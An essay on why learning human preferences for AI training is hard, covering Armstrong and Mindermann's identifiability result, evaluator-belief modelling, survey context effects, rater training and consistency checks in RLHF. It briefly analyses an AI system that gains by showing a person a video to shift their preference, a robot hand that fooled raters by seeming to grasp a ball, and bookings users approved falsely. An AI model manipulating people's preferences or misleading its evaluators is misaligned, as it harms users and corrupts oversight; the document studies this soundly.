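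Most people would call this manipulation, which assumes that the answer before the video is the real one and the answer after it is a distortion. But we sometimes trust the later answer more, as we would if the system had pointed out a carbon monoxide alarm instead. To tell the video from the alarm, the system needs a theory of which influences improve an answer and which spoil it.

Designers could try to remove the incentive by having the system assume that the person's preference was fixed before it did anything. Under that assumption, showing the video could change what the person says about an open window, but not how much an open window is worth. If the system had information that the video adds 3 to people's answers, it would subtract 3 from the 4 and get 1. But it would have to learn from somewhere that the extra 3 is an error.

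### One behaviour, many preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that watching what people do can't supply this knowledge. They describe a person by two things. A reward function gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner turns those values into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's good sense, biases and lapses:

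behaviour = planner(reward function)

An observer sees only a person's behaviour, not their reward function or the planner that turns it into actions. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function, because some planner would produce the same behaviour whatever reward function it received. More observations wouldn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

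Applied to the window, the result means that all of these explanations fit equally well:

| What the person wants | How they act on it | What the video did |
|---|---|---|
| The window closed | Sensibly, unless a video misleads them | Manipulated them |
| Whatever they choose at the time | Always sensibly | Gave them a new preference, which they satisfied |
| The window open | A bias stops them until a video removes it | Helped them |
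| Nothing in particular | By habit | Triggered a different habit |
| The opposite of whatever they choose | Always wrongly | Led to a different mistake |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well, doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. Since that program must reproduce the person's behaviour, it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The second, fourth and fifth explanations in the table come very close to that minimum, because each takes the behaviour as given and adds a line or two.

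A sensible explanation has to contain much more information, because it must describe each bias and its size, including why an anchor seems to shift the price of chocolate more than the price of wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that behaviour doesn't contain this information, since people from different cultures disagree about which decisions are rational, and one person's view can change with the order of the questions. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the crude explanations over the sensible one.

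They offer this last step as a conjecture, because nobody has written down a complete sensible explanation and measured its length. But another part of the argument doesn't depend on it. Take the correct explanation, reverse the sign of every value, and have the planner reverse it back. The behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer, so simplicity can't even show whether a person wants something or wants to avoid it. (This holds for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.)

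*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a smaller result of the same kind. Suppose two people leave identical records of messages and feelings but want different things. A method that uses only the records must treat them alike, so it will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time, however long the records are. Reliable statements of what each person wants would distinguish them, and an intervention or a justified limit on what they might want could too. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's reasoning, calling a statement reliable already assumes something about the planner.

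### Assumptions about error

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions they did not learn from observation. Developers can build such assumptions into a system.

RLHF infers preferences from choices using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that raters choose the better answer more often than the worse one. This rules out people who always pick what they don't want, and it also rules out context effects, because the model doesn't allow for systematic errors.

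A developer can correct for a particular context effect by adding a narrower assumption. Suppose an answer wins 70% of comparisons when it is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. If the side has no bearing on quality and helps whichever answer is there by the same amount, the true figure is midway between the two in log odds, at about 60%. Someone who believed that raters read the right-hand answer more carefully could still insist on 50%, and more votes of the same kind wouldn't refute them. Few people would take that position, which is why shuffling answers is uncontroversial. People don't agree in this way about the order of the two questions on foreign reporters.

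*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) concerns how people value future rewards. Most methods for inferring preferences from behaviour assume that a day's delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion whenever the delay comes. But people seem to mind a delay most when they could otherwise have the reward immediately, so someone may plan to eat fruit tomorrow and then choose chocolate when tomorrow comes. A system that assumes a constant proportion could wrongly infer that the person never meant to eat the fruit.

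Every method of inferring preferences from behaviour must assume some link between the two. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a complete account of that link would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers giving the system a list of known biases, but the list would omit any that psychologists haven't discovered. If the system instead learns the biases along with the preferences, the original problem returns unless something limits what the biases can be.

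*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that the limits could come from people's restricted time and mental capacity. The system would assume that people use both reasonably, and would give more weight to decisions they had thought about longer. This would help with a rater who clicks in a hurry, but less with the person in the room, who could think about fresh air for an hour after the video.

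*Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives a more hopeful answer, because people want many things only as a means to other things. We can predict that someone would want to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe, even if we have never seen them make such a choice, because the catastrophe would destroy so much else they care about. A system that reasoned this way would have to learn far fewer preferences directly. It would still have to learn those accurately, because any error would carry over to the preferences it inferred from them.

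A system that is only fairly confident in its assumptions may still manipulate people. Suppose it assigns a probability of p to the person's values after the video being the ones that count. Leaving the window closed is worth 2. Showing the video is worth 4 if the new values count and 1 if they don't, or 1 + 3p on average, so the system shows it whenever p is more than a third. If a more gripping video could raise the value of an open window to 100, a p of just over 1% would be enough. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system may pursue an unlikely preference because it would be so easy to satisfy. Designers could limit this effect by capping how much any preference can count.

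### Preferences about preferences

Armstrong suggests consulting people's meta-preferences, meaning what they want their preferences to depend on. The person in the room would probably agree, if they knew all the facts, that a video about mountain climbing shouldn't decide whether the window is open. Armstrong wants the system to give these meta-preferences priority over particular choices, especially in unfamiliar situations. He doubts that a system would discover this priority by watching ordinary decisions, and admits that his alternative isn't really defined yet.

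Meta-preferences are also reports, and context can affect them. Someone who has just enjoyed the video may say they are glad it opened their eyes. Asking about general principles probably avoids some of the pressure of the moment, but the answers still depend on context.

We could also examine how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a very strong hand. She could be staying in the game because she has worked out the odds and wants to win his money, or because she judges from Bob's confidence that his hand is even better and wants to lose in order to flatter him. Her reasoning would reveal which aim she had, if we could read it and knew what each part meant. We mostly can't do this for human brains, and the reasons people give aloud are unreliable, as the experiments with switched choices found.

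### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Sometimes a rating is misleading because the evaluator is mistaken about what the AI did. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a well-known case in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle, so the evaluators rewarded it. A system with an accurate model of the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to the grasping they thought they saw.

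Lang and Forré treat a rating as a sum over the features that matter to the evaluator. Each feature contributes its value multiplied by how strongly the evaluator believes it to be present. In one of their examples, a child called Alice rates four stories:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear storytelling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
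| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Stories 2 and 4 contain only non-linear storytelling and moral lessons. Alice's ratings of them fit only if she values non-linear storytelling at 2 and moral lessons at −1. Her rating of story 3 then implies that she values scariness at 1, and her rating of story 1 implies that she values rule-breaking at −2. These four ratings are enough to predict how she would rate any other story described by these features.

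The method fails when the evaluator never notices a feature. In another example, someone rates computer programs and overlooks a security flaw in one of them. Their ratings contain no information about how they value security, so a system could fit the ratings perfectly while treating flaws as desirable. Adding one program in which the evaluator notices a security flaw solves the problem, even if they miss the first one. More generally, the values can be recovered if the evaluator's beliefs about the examples can be combined to cover every mix of features that can occur.

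This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because Lang and Forré assume that the system already has information about what the evaluator believes and how those beliefs produce a rating. They accept that having this information exactly is unrealistic and propose using large AI models to approximate it, but they have not yet tested the idea in practice.

The approach suits cases like the false ticket bookings, where a system with a good model of users' beliefs would infer that they approved because they thought the booking had succeeded. It helps much less in the window case, because the person there has no false belief about what the system did.

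### A stable preference behind the mistakes

The argument so far has assumed that there is a true preference to find. Many behavioural economists assume this too, and treat inconsistent choices as mistakes. They try to work out what a person would have chosen without the mistake, and use that as the measure of what is good for the person. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this preference purification and argue that it rests on a doubtful picture of the mind, in which each person contains a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Behavioural economists study the shell in detail but assume that the agent exists and has consistent preferences.

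Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with an experiment on coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others, who were given the mug and could sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. Someone with unlimited attention and perfect logic might settle on either figure, or one in between.

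In another experiment, workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, than just after lunch. Their hunger at the time is a poor reason for choosing next week's snack, but correcting for it doesn't show whether they really want an apple or a Mars bar.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product at different prices, a customer who wants to pay less but picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake by an objective standard. Similarly, a rater makes a mistake if they prefer an AI answer because they missed an error in its arithmetic. There is usually no such standard for tone or tact.

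Defenders of purification deny that they need to assume an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, and makes no claim about such an agent. In a later reply, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that the philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of their main targets, does not fully endorse the approach they criticised.

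Structural rationality avoids the odd psychological assumptions, but it doesn't determine how much a person values the mug. Someone who values it at $3.12 whether buying or selling is coherent, and so is someone who values it at $7.12. A purified preference is therefore most convincing when a person's other settled attitudes all support the same answer, as they do with the energy tariff.

### Preferences formed while answering

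The psychologist Paul Slovic, who ran the experiments on bets with Lichtenstein, became one of the best-known advocates of a different view, that people often have no existing preference to report and construct one from the considerations the question brings to mind. On this view, choosing between bets and pricing them produce different preferences, and it is a mistake to ask which is the real one.

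The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler take a similar position about a cafeteria where people tend to choose whatever is displayed most prominently. Infante and colleagues quote them as writing that in such a case the customers' "true 'preferences' do not formally exist". Yet Sunstein and Thaler also want the cafeteria's director to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement. Infante and colleagues ask how the director could find out that judgement if it depends on the display.

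A constructed preference is not necessarily arbitrary. Raters can apply firm standards to each comparison, and most students whose prices were shifted by an anchor still valued the better wine more. If preferences are constructed, a developer can still learn from the parts that stay the same when conditions change. For the rest, the developer has to choose the conditions in which raters form a view, and that choice partly determines what the model learns to do.

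It is hard to tell from evidence whether people report a stable preference with error or construct one each time they are asked. Stable answers, such as those about life satisfaction, fit both accounts. Unstable answers do too, because a defender of stable preferences can blame the method of asking. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests that more experiments alone won't solve this problem, because a person who wants nothing in particular and a person with firm wants can behave identically if the processes that turn their wants into actions differ in the right way.

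### Choices that survive every acceptable context

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to avoid assuming that a preference lies behind people's choices. They use the parts of those choices that are consistent and leave the rest undecided. They call a feature of the situation, such as a default, a label or an anchor, an ancillary condition if it may affect the choice but shouldn't affect how anyone evaluates the options. Option x is "unambiguously chosen" over option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, under any of the conditions the analyst accepts.

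Suppose a rater can choose between a frank answer, a flattering answer and a wrong one, and always takes the highest-ranked answer on offer.

| Context | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Ordinary page | Frank, flattering, wrong |
| After a compliment from the chatbot | Flattering, frank, wrong |
| Page that cuts off each answer after one line | Wrong, flattering, frank |

If the analyst accepts the first two contexts, the frank and flattering answers both rank above the wrong one, but neither ranks above the other. If the analyst also accepts the third, none of the answers can be ranked. If the analyst accepts only the ordinary page, all three can be ranked, and the frank answer comes first.

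The result therefore depends on which contexts the analyst includes. Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to drop choices made under confusion or manipulation. They want any exclusion stated openly and justified by objective criteria where possible. Nearly everyone would drop the page that cuts off the answers. Dropping the compliment is more contentious, and requires the same judgement as calling the mountain video manipulation.

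Bernheim and Rangel separate ancillary conditions from features of an option by asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. A red car is still red if a planner chooses it for you, so its colour is a feature of the car. The time at which you choose is an ancillary condition because it is part of the act of choosing. If someone prefers flattery about their café today and frankness a year later, Bernheim and Rangel would treat the two judgements as conflicting guidance. They say that patterns of choice can't resolve conflicts of this kind.

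The approach can't rank options in a circle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a. If it did, a person offered all three would have to choose one, which is impossible if they never choose any of the options when a certain other one is available. When context matters only a little, the approach gives nearly the same results as ordinary economics.

Anchored prices show how this works for amounts. Suppose one person would ask for $3.55 to hear the unpleasant noise after a low number and $5.76 after a high one, the two averages in the experiment by Ariely and colleagues. Paying them $6 to listen would clearly make them better off and paying them $3 clearly would not, but their choices don't settle whether $4.50 would.

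But because Bernheim and Rangel avoid overruling anyone's choices, they often can't say which option is better. They discuss a shopper who picks strawberry jam over any single rival but buys nothing when offered thirty flavours. Strawberry and buying nothing then both count as best among the thirty, because the shopper has chosen each over its rivals in some situation. Similarly, they could never rank a flattering answer below a frank one if the rater had chosen it over the frank one even once under acceptable conditions.

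This strictness makes the definition difficult to apply to ratings of AI answers. If a rater chooses the correct answer 98% of the time and the wrong one by mistake the other 2%, a literal reading of the definition leaves the comparison undecided. To separate mistakes from real reversals, a developer would need enough repeated judgements of the same comparison in each context, and most preference datasets contain only one.

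### What people have in mind when they rate their lives

A researcher could ask people about their well-being directly instead of inferring it from their choices. Bernheim argues that this approach also has serious conceptual problems. Even without context effects, we would need to know what a happiness score measures.

Economists often treat happiness scores as utility, a number that summarises how well a person's preferences are satisfied. But they disagree on whether the number covers the present or a whole lifetime, and whether it includes the well-being of family and friends. In *What Do Happiness Data Mean?*, Benjamin, Debnam Guzman and colleagues (2021) asked survey respondents what they had considered when giving their scores. In the first survey, 3,040 Americans answered one of eight well-being questions and then reported how much weight they had given to various periods, people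 and parts of life. In the second, 1,497 Americans answered five such questions and divided 100 points among periods and among groups of people.

In the second survey, people who rated how happy they had felt yesterday put 88% of the weight on the past week. On the other four questions, including the standard ones about happiness and life satisfaction, people put 47% to 58% of the weight on the past week. Most of the remainder went to earlier periods, and 11% to 14% went to the future. People gave themselves 77% of the weight when they rated their happiness and 72% when they rated their satisfaction with life, and they gave most of the rest to their families.

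Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the standard questions don't match any of the usual definitions of utility. Two people with identical lives might give different scores because they interpreted the same question differently. Suppose each would rate their own situation at 8 and their family's at 5. One considers only their own situation and answers 8, while the other weighs the two equally and answers 6.5. Neither has made a mistake, and randomising the order of the questions wouldn't remove the difference.

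Such differences can distort comparisons between groups. On the standard happiness question, people aged 18 to 35 put 12 percentage points more weight on the past week than people over 55 did. When the question asked about yesterday, the gap shrank to 3 points. Small changes in wording also altered whom people had in mind. People gave their family 10% of the weight when rating their "personal well-being" and 54% when rating the well-being of "you and your family". An apparent context effect may therefore reflect a change in what the question is about.

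These findings depend on people knowing how they arrived at their answers, and the experiments with switched choices give reason to doubt that they do. Benjamin and colleagues found some reassuring evidence in the first survey, where the average weights on different parts of life, such as health and income, correlated at .77 with the importance implied by people's hypothetical choices in an earlier study. This correlation supports the averages more than any one person's account.

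People also don't always choose what they expect will make them happiest. Benjamin and colleagues describe earlier research in which graduating medical students ranked the hospital training programmes they wanted to join and predicted their well-being in each. The students usually preferred the programme where they expected to be happiest, but prestige and career prospects also influenced their rankings. A system that maximised their predicted happiness would sometimes have sent them to a programme that wasn't their first choice.

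Benjamin and colleagues advise researchers to word each question to fit the quantity they need to measure, and to ask some respondents how they interpreted it. They consider the question about yesterday the closest to a clean measure of a person's own current well-being. But an AI system rewarded for raising that score would not be rewarded for anything that improves people's lives only later.

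## Tests of ways to reduce the distortion

Even when careful wording makes clear what a question is about, an earlier question can still influence the answer. Gallup largely fixed this in 2009 by adding one transition question about personal life. Stone, Walentynowicz and colleagues (2022), including Deaton, tested whether other buffers could also protect a life rating.

### Keeping other questions away from a life rating

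Stone and colleagues recruited 4,500 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. A question about the political atmosphere in the country again affected how people rated their lives. The team tried three remedies, which added either buffer questions or text meant to redirect people's attention, and only one reduced the effect. In a second study, with a nationally representative sample of 906 people, the political question again affected life ratings, but the remedy did not work.

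The second study was probably too small to rule the remedy out. Suppose the team divided the 906 people into three equal groups, ratings had a standard deviation of 2, and the political question lowered them by 0.6 of a point, as it did for Gallup. The standard error of the difference between two groups would then be about 0.16. A remedy that removed half of the effect would raise ratings by 0.3, and a study of this size would miss that slightly more often than not. Even so, two of the three remedies failed in the larger study, so a survey designer can't assume that a sensible-looking buffer works.

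Asking about well-being first is safer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, publishes guidelines for national statistics offices. The current edition, OECD (2025), recommends asking about well-being straight after the opening questions that establish who is eligible for the survey. Where that isn't practical, the well-being questions should at least not follow anything about income, politics, employment, discrimination or being a victim of crime. Questions about age, gender and household composition are better to place nearby. The guidelines also recommend a short introductory text as a buffer, though this is worth testing because Stone and colleagues found mixed results.

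Asking a well-being question first takes no extra time, and it removes the influence of the rest of the questionnaire, though not of what was already on people's minds. But the World Happiness Report pointed out in 2013 that several well-being questions can't all come first, and that moving them to the front of an established survey may distort answers to the questions that now follow. A rater comparing fifty pairs of AI answers has the same problem, because only one comparison can come first.

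When a statistics office changes a question, the OECD recommends giving the old and new versions to parallel samples for a while. If Gallup had split its sample this way from the beginning of 2008, Deaton would have had undisturbed ratings for that year and would not have needed to reconstruct them. Splitting the sample makes the results less precise, since each version gets only half of the respondents. With 5,000 people, the ideal sample size under the OECD guidelines, a split sample would measure the effect of a change to within about 0.11 of a point. That margin is small enough to detect an effect like Gallup's, but larger than the recession's direct effect on the national average.

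### Teaching raters the rule that an algorithm assumes

Algorithms that learn from comparisons are based on an assumption about how raters choose. If the assumption is wrong, researchers can change the algorithm or try to change how raters choose. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*.

Participants learned a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle moves around a grid. Players lose a point for each move, gain one for each coin, and gain 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then saw pairs of short paths from the same starting place and said which they preferred. Because the researchers had set the point values themselves, they could compare what an algorithm learned with the true values, which developers can't do for chatbot answers.

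Raters could judge a path by the points the vehicle has scored so far or by the best final score it can still reach. The paper calls the first rule partial return and the second regret. Suppose the destination is five moves away. One path makes three moves towards it and collects nothing, for a score of −3. The other makes three moves away from it and collects two coins, for a score of −1. Judging by points so far favours the path with the coins by 2. But the direct path can still reach a final score of 45, and the other only 41 if there are no more coins, so judging by the best final score favours the direct path by 4.

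Under the logistic formula used earlier for RLHF, the first rule predicts that raters will choose the coins 88% of the time, and the second predicts that they will choose the direct path 98% of the time. An algorithm that assumes the wrong rule will misinterpret their choices. For example, if raters choose the direct path and the algorithm assumes they were counting points so far, it will infer that coins are bad.

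Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways of moving people towards one rule or the other. In one experiment, they showed the relevant number beside each path without telling people to use it. In another, they taught people to calculate it, with practice and feedback. In the third, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage the first rule, or which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage the second.

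| Method | People per group | Choices matching "points so far", without and with the method | Choices matching "best final score", without and with the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the number | 39 to 43 | 48.6%, 75.3% | 55.9%, 75.8% |
| Training | 10 | 53.7%, 75.5% | 68.8%, 75.4% |
| Training in one game, rating in another | 10 | 60.0%, 86.3% | 72.9%, 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8%, 65.2% | 69.9%, 68.7% |

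Displaying the number worked well for both rules, but it requires knowing the true values in advance, in which case a developer wouldn't need raters. Training also worked for both rules within the same game. In a follow-up, participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then rated paths in a space game with different values. People who had learned to count points kept doing so, but training in the other rule made no difference. People trained in the other rule found it harder to stay focused and were less confident that they could work out the number, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training had tired them. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people already followed that rule 73% of the time.

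Rewording the question is the easiest method, but its effects are the least predictable. It moved people about ten points towards the first rule but did not move them towards the second. In a version of the game with tunnels that lead to random places, neither reworded question significantly shifted people towards the rule it was meant to encourage, and one shifted them towards a different rule.

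All the results except those in the first row come from groups of nine or ten people. The significance tests count each of their several hundred judgements separately, so a few unusual people could have a large influence.

The researchers also checked whether the changed choices led to better learning. They repeatedly trained reward functions on parts of the data and counted how often a vehicle following the learned rewards would perform almost perfectly. Displaying the number helped for both rules, and the other methods usually helped too, but these conclusions come from reading graphs, without statistical tests. The question about decision-making and the training that failed to carry over to the space game both improved the learned rewards without making people's choices match the rule any better.

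Training people to judge paths by the points scored so far had the opposite result in the original game. Their choices matched the rule much better, but the algorithm learned worse rewards from them than from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the choice of paths. If two paths have the same number of moves, adding a bonus to every move doesn't change which one scores higher, so comparing them can't rule the bonus out. But a vehicle trained with that bonus may drive around forever to collect it. Only pairs in which one path ends early would reveal the mistake, so training raters better can't make up for a lack of such pairs.

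### Ratings that fit better without being truer

After the training experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for the rule based on the best final score and 4.2 for the rule based on points so far. People trained to count points followed that rule in three-quarters of their choices, though many had reservations about it. Untrained people's choices matched it only slightly more often than chance. Training therefore made people's reports easier to interpret with the algorithm but less like their own judgements.

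Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they want to change how people express their values without changing the values themselves. That distinction is clear in the game, where everyone had learned that a coin was worth one point and had to pass a comprehension test, but much less clear for chatbot answers, where nobody has set the values.

Suppose a developer tells raters to prefer answers that cite more sources. The raters will probably become more consistent and agree with each other more, and the reward model will predict their choices better. These usual measures of data quality would improve whether the instruction reminded raters of something they care about or replaced their preference with the developer's.

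A developer may have good reason to impose a standard on raters. A developer that wants accurate medical answers should train raters to check facts, even if they would otherwise have chosen the friendlier answer. The ratings then measure how well an answer meets the developer's standard, and the developer shouldn't present them as evidence of what people prefer.

Knowing what the ratings are for can also affect them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people changed their answers when they believed they were training an AI, sometimes answering against their own judgement to teach it a norm.

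Researchers could collect judgements of both outcomes and decisions instead of training every rater in one rule. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, an algorithm learns from judgements of outcomes that winning is better than losing, and from judgements of decisions that buying a ticket was a mistake. It could learn from both if each judgement were labelled with the question the rater answered.

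### Asking about feelings as they happen

Another approach is to replace people's overall rating of their lives with reports of how they feel at particular times. In experience sampling, a phone prompts people several times a day to say how they feel at that moment. In day reconstruction, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as commuting or lunch, and report how they felt during each. Researchers then average the reports.

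*Measuring affect dynamics* argues for experience sampling, in which people report their feelings at the time. This avoids a problem with ratings made afterward, which are influenced too much by the last and most intense moments of an emotional experience. The paper also argues that a general report of feelings can be distorted by whatever is on people's minds, such as a question about politics they have just answered. But for evidence it cites Schimmack and Oishi's meta-analysis, which found only a small average effect of question order.

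Lucas has doubts about momentary measures because much of the case for them rests on the claim that context badly distorts overall ratings, and he thinks that claim has held up poorly. Researchers also have less evidence about the reliability and validity of momentary reports than they have for the standard satisfaction questions.

Gallup's experiment suggests that context affects reports of recent feelings, but less than it affects ladder ratings. The 1.7-point rise in reported stress amounts to about 0.03 standard deviations (if two in five people report a lot of stress), compared with 0.3 for the ladder. This comparison understates how sensitive the questions about feelings are, because they came later in the interview. *Additional Conceptual and Measurement Issues*, a US National Academies chapter on measuring people's experiences, also lists context and question order among the possible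 sources of bias in these measures.

When prompts are repeated, earlier ones become context for later ones. By the ninth prompt of the day, someone may assume that the researcher wants to hear what has changed since the eighth, and exaggerate small differences. This would follow from the same rules of conversation that Strack and colleagues used to explain their dating experiment. People may also ignore prompts when they are busy, which would leave the most demanding parts of the day out of the average.

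Momentary reports also take more effort to collect. According to *The effects of assessment intensity on participant burden, compliance, within-person variance*, people in studies of how feelings change typically receive seven to ten questionnaires a day. The OECD estimates that adding a question about feelings to a diary of the day takes five minutes, while its three-question core module, which includes a question on life satisfaction, takes about one minute. Single questions about yesterday are quicker, but they need a sample of at least 2,000 people because yesterday may have been unusual for any one person.

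The OECD calls diaries the "gold standard" for measuring feelings in population surveys, but recommends asking about life satisfaction in the same survey. Feelings and life satisfaction can differ for good reasons. Someone caring for a dying parent may feel miserable most of the day and still think they are living as they should. An average of momentary feelings therefore cannot correct a distorted life rating.

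Momentary reports would be a particularly poor substitute in RLHF. A thumbs-up on a chatbot's message is already close to a momentary report, and users would rate the flattering answer about the café highly.

### Checks on comparisons of AI answers

Developers can also build checks into the rating task. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating items in different sessions, varying the wording of equivalent items and randomising the order.

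| Method | What it can detect or remove | What it misses | Cost | Evidence that it improves a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | A preference for one position | A preference for longer or more flattering answers | Almost none | Removes position bias by design, but no direct test of the gain |
| Repeated items | Answers with no stable preference behind them | Biases that recur each time | One extra judgement per repeat | None |
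| Equivalent wordings | Sensitivity to phrasing | Biases that all the wordings share | Extra judgements, and people to confirm that the wordings are equivalent | None |
| Dropping or down-weighting inconsistent raters | Some careless answers | Consistent biases | Enough repeats to assess each rater | An open question, according to Ghafouri and colleagues |

Randomising the order works only if it happens while people are rating. Before training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also added a copy of each comparison with the two sides reversed, so that the algorithm couldn't learn to favour a side. This is sensible, but it wouldn't repair data in which one model's answers had always appeared on the left, because those answers would win just as often in the reversed copies.

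Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers worried about the cost of repeats and rewordings may need them for only a small subset of comparisons, though they don't know how small. The number needed depends on what the developer wants to learn. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, a developer could repeat 2,000 and estimate, to within about two percentage points, how often raters agree with themselves. But if 500 raters shared the work, each would do only four repeats, and estimating one rater's consistency to within ten points takes about 80. A developer could therefore learn from a modest number of repeats that a dataset has a problem, but not which raters to drop.

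There is also no obvious way to recruit more consistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in their measure of inconsistency. The comparison of strict and lenient raters cast doubt on that measure, so better predictors may still be found.

Equivalent wordings are harder to use than exact repeats, because someone has to decide what counts as equivalent. In a small extra survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, about 13% of raters gave inconsistent scores to prompts that differed slightly in wording. Some of them may have thought the difference was meaningful, as shoppers may with "75% lean".

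Nobody has shown that dropping inconsistent raters makes harm labels more accurate. Meta tried a similar filter, keeping only unanimous comparisons, but it did not improve the reward model.

A developer could drop inconsistent answers instead of inconsistent raters, by asking about every pair twice and keeping only the choices that people repeat. If raters choose answer A with probability p each time, independently, A's share of the choices that remain is:

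p² / [p² + (1 − p)²]

This share is always on the same side of 50% as p, but further from 50%. If all raters are alike, the filter can't change which answer wins, and it makes any bias look stronger. Suppose A should win 45% of the time but wins 57% because it is on the left. After the filter, it wins 64%.

Swapping the answers before asking again gives a different result. The same bias now helps B, and A wins only 33% of the time. If the developer keeps only the choices that survive the swap, A's share is

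(0.57 × 0.33) / (0.57 × 0.33 + 0.43 × 0.67)

or about 40%, so B wins, as it should. The two biases cancel exactly in the log odds, provided they are equally strong, although A's deficit looks larger than it really is. The swap doubles the cost of each comparison, and it corrects only for influences that the developer can reverse.
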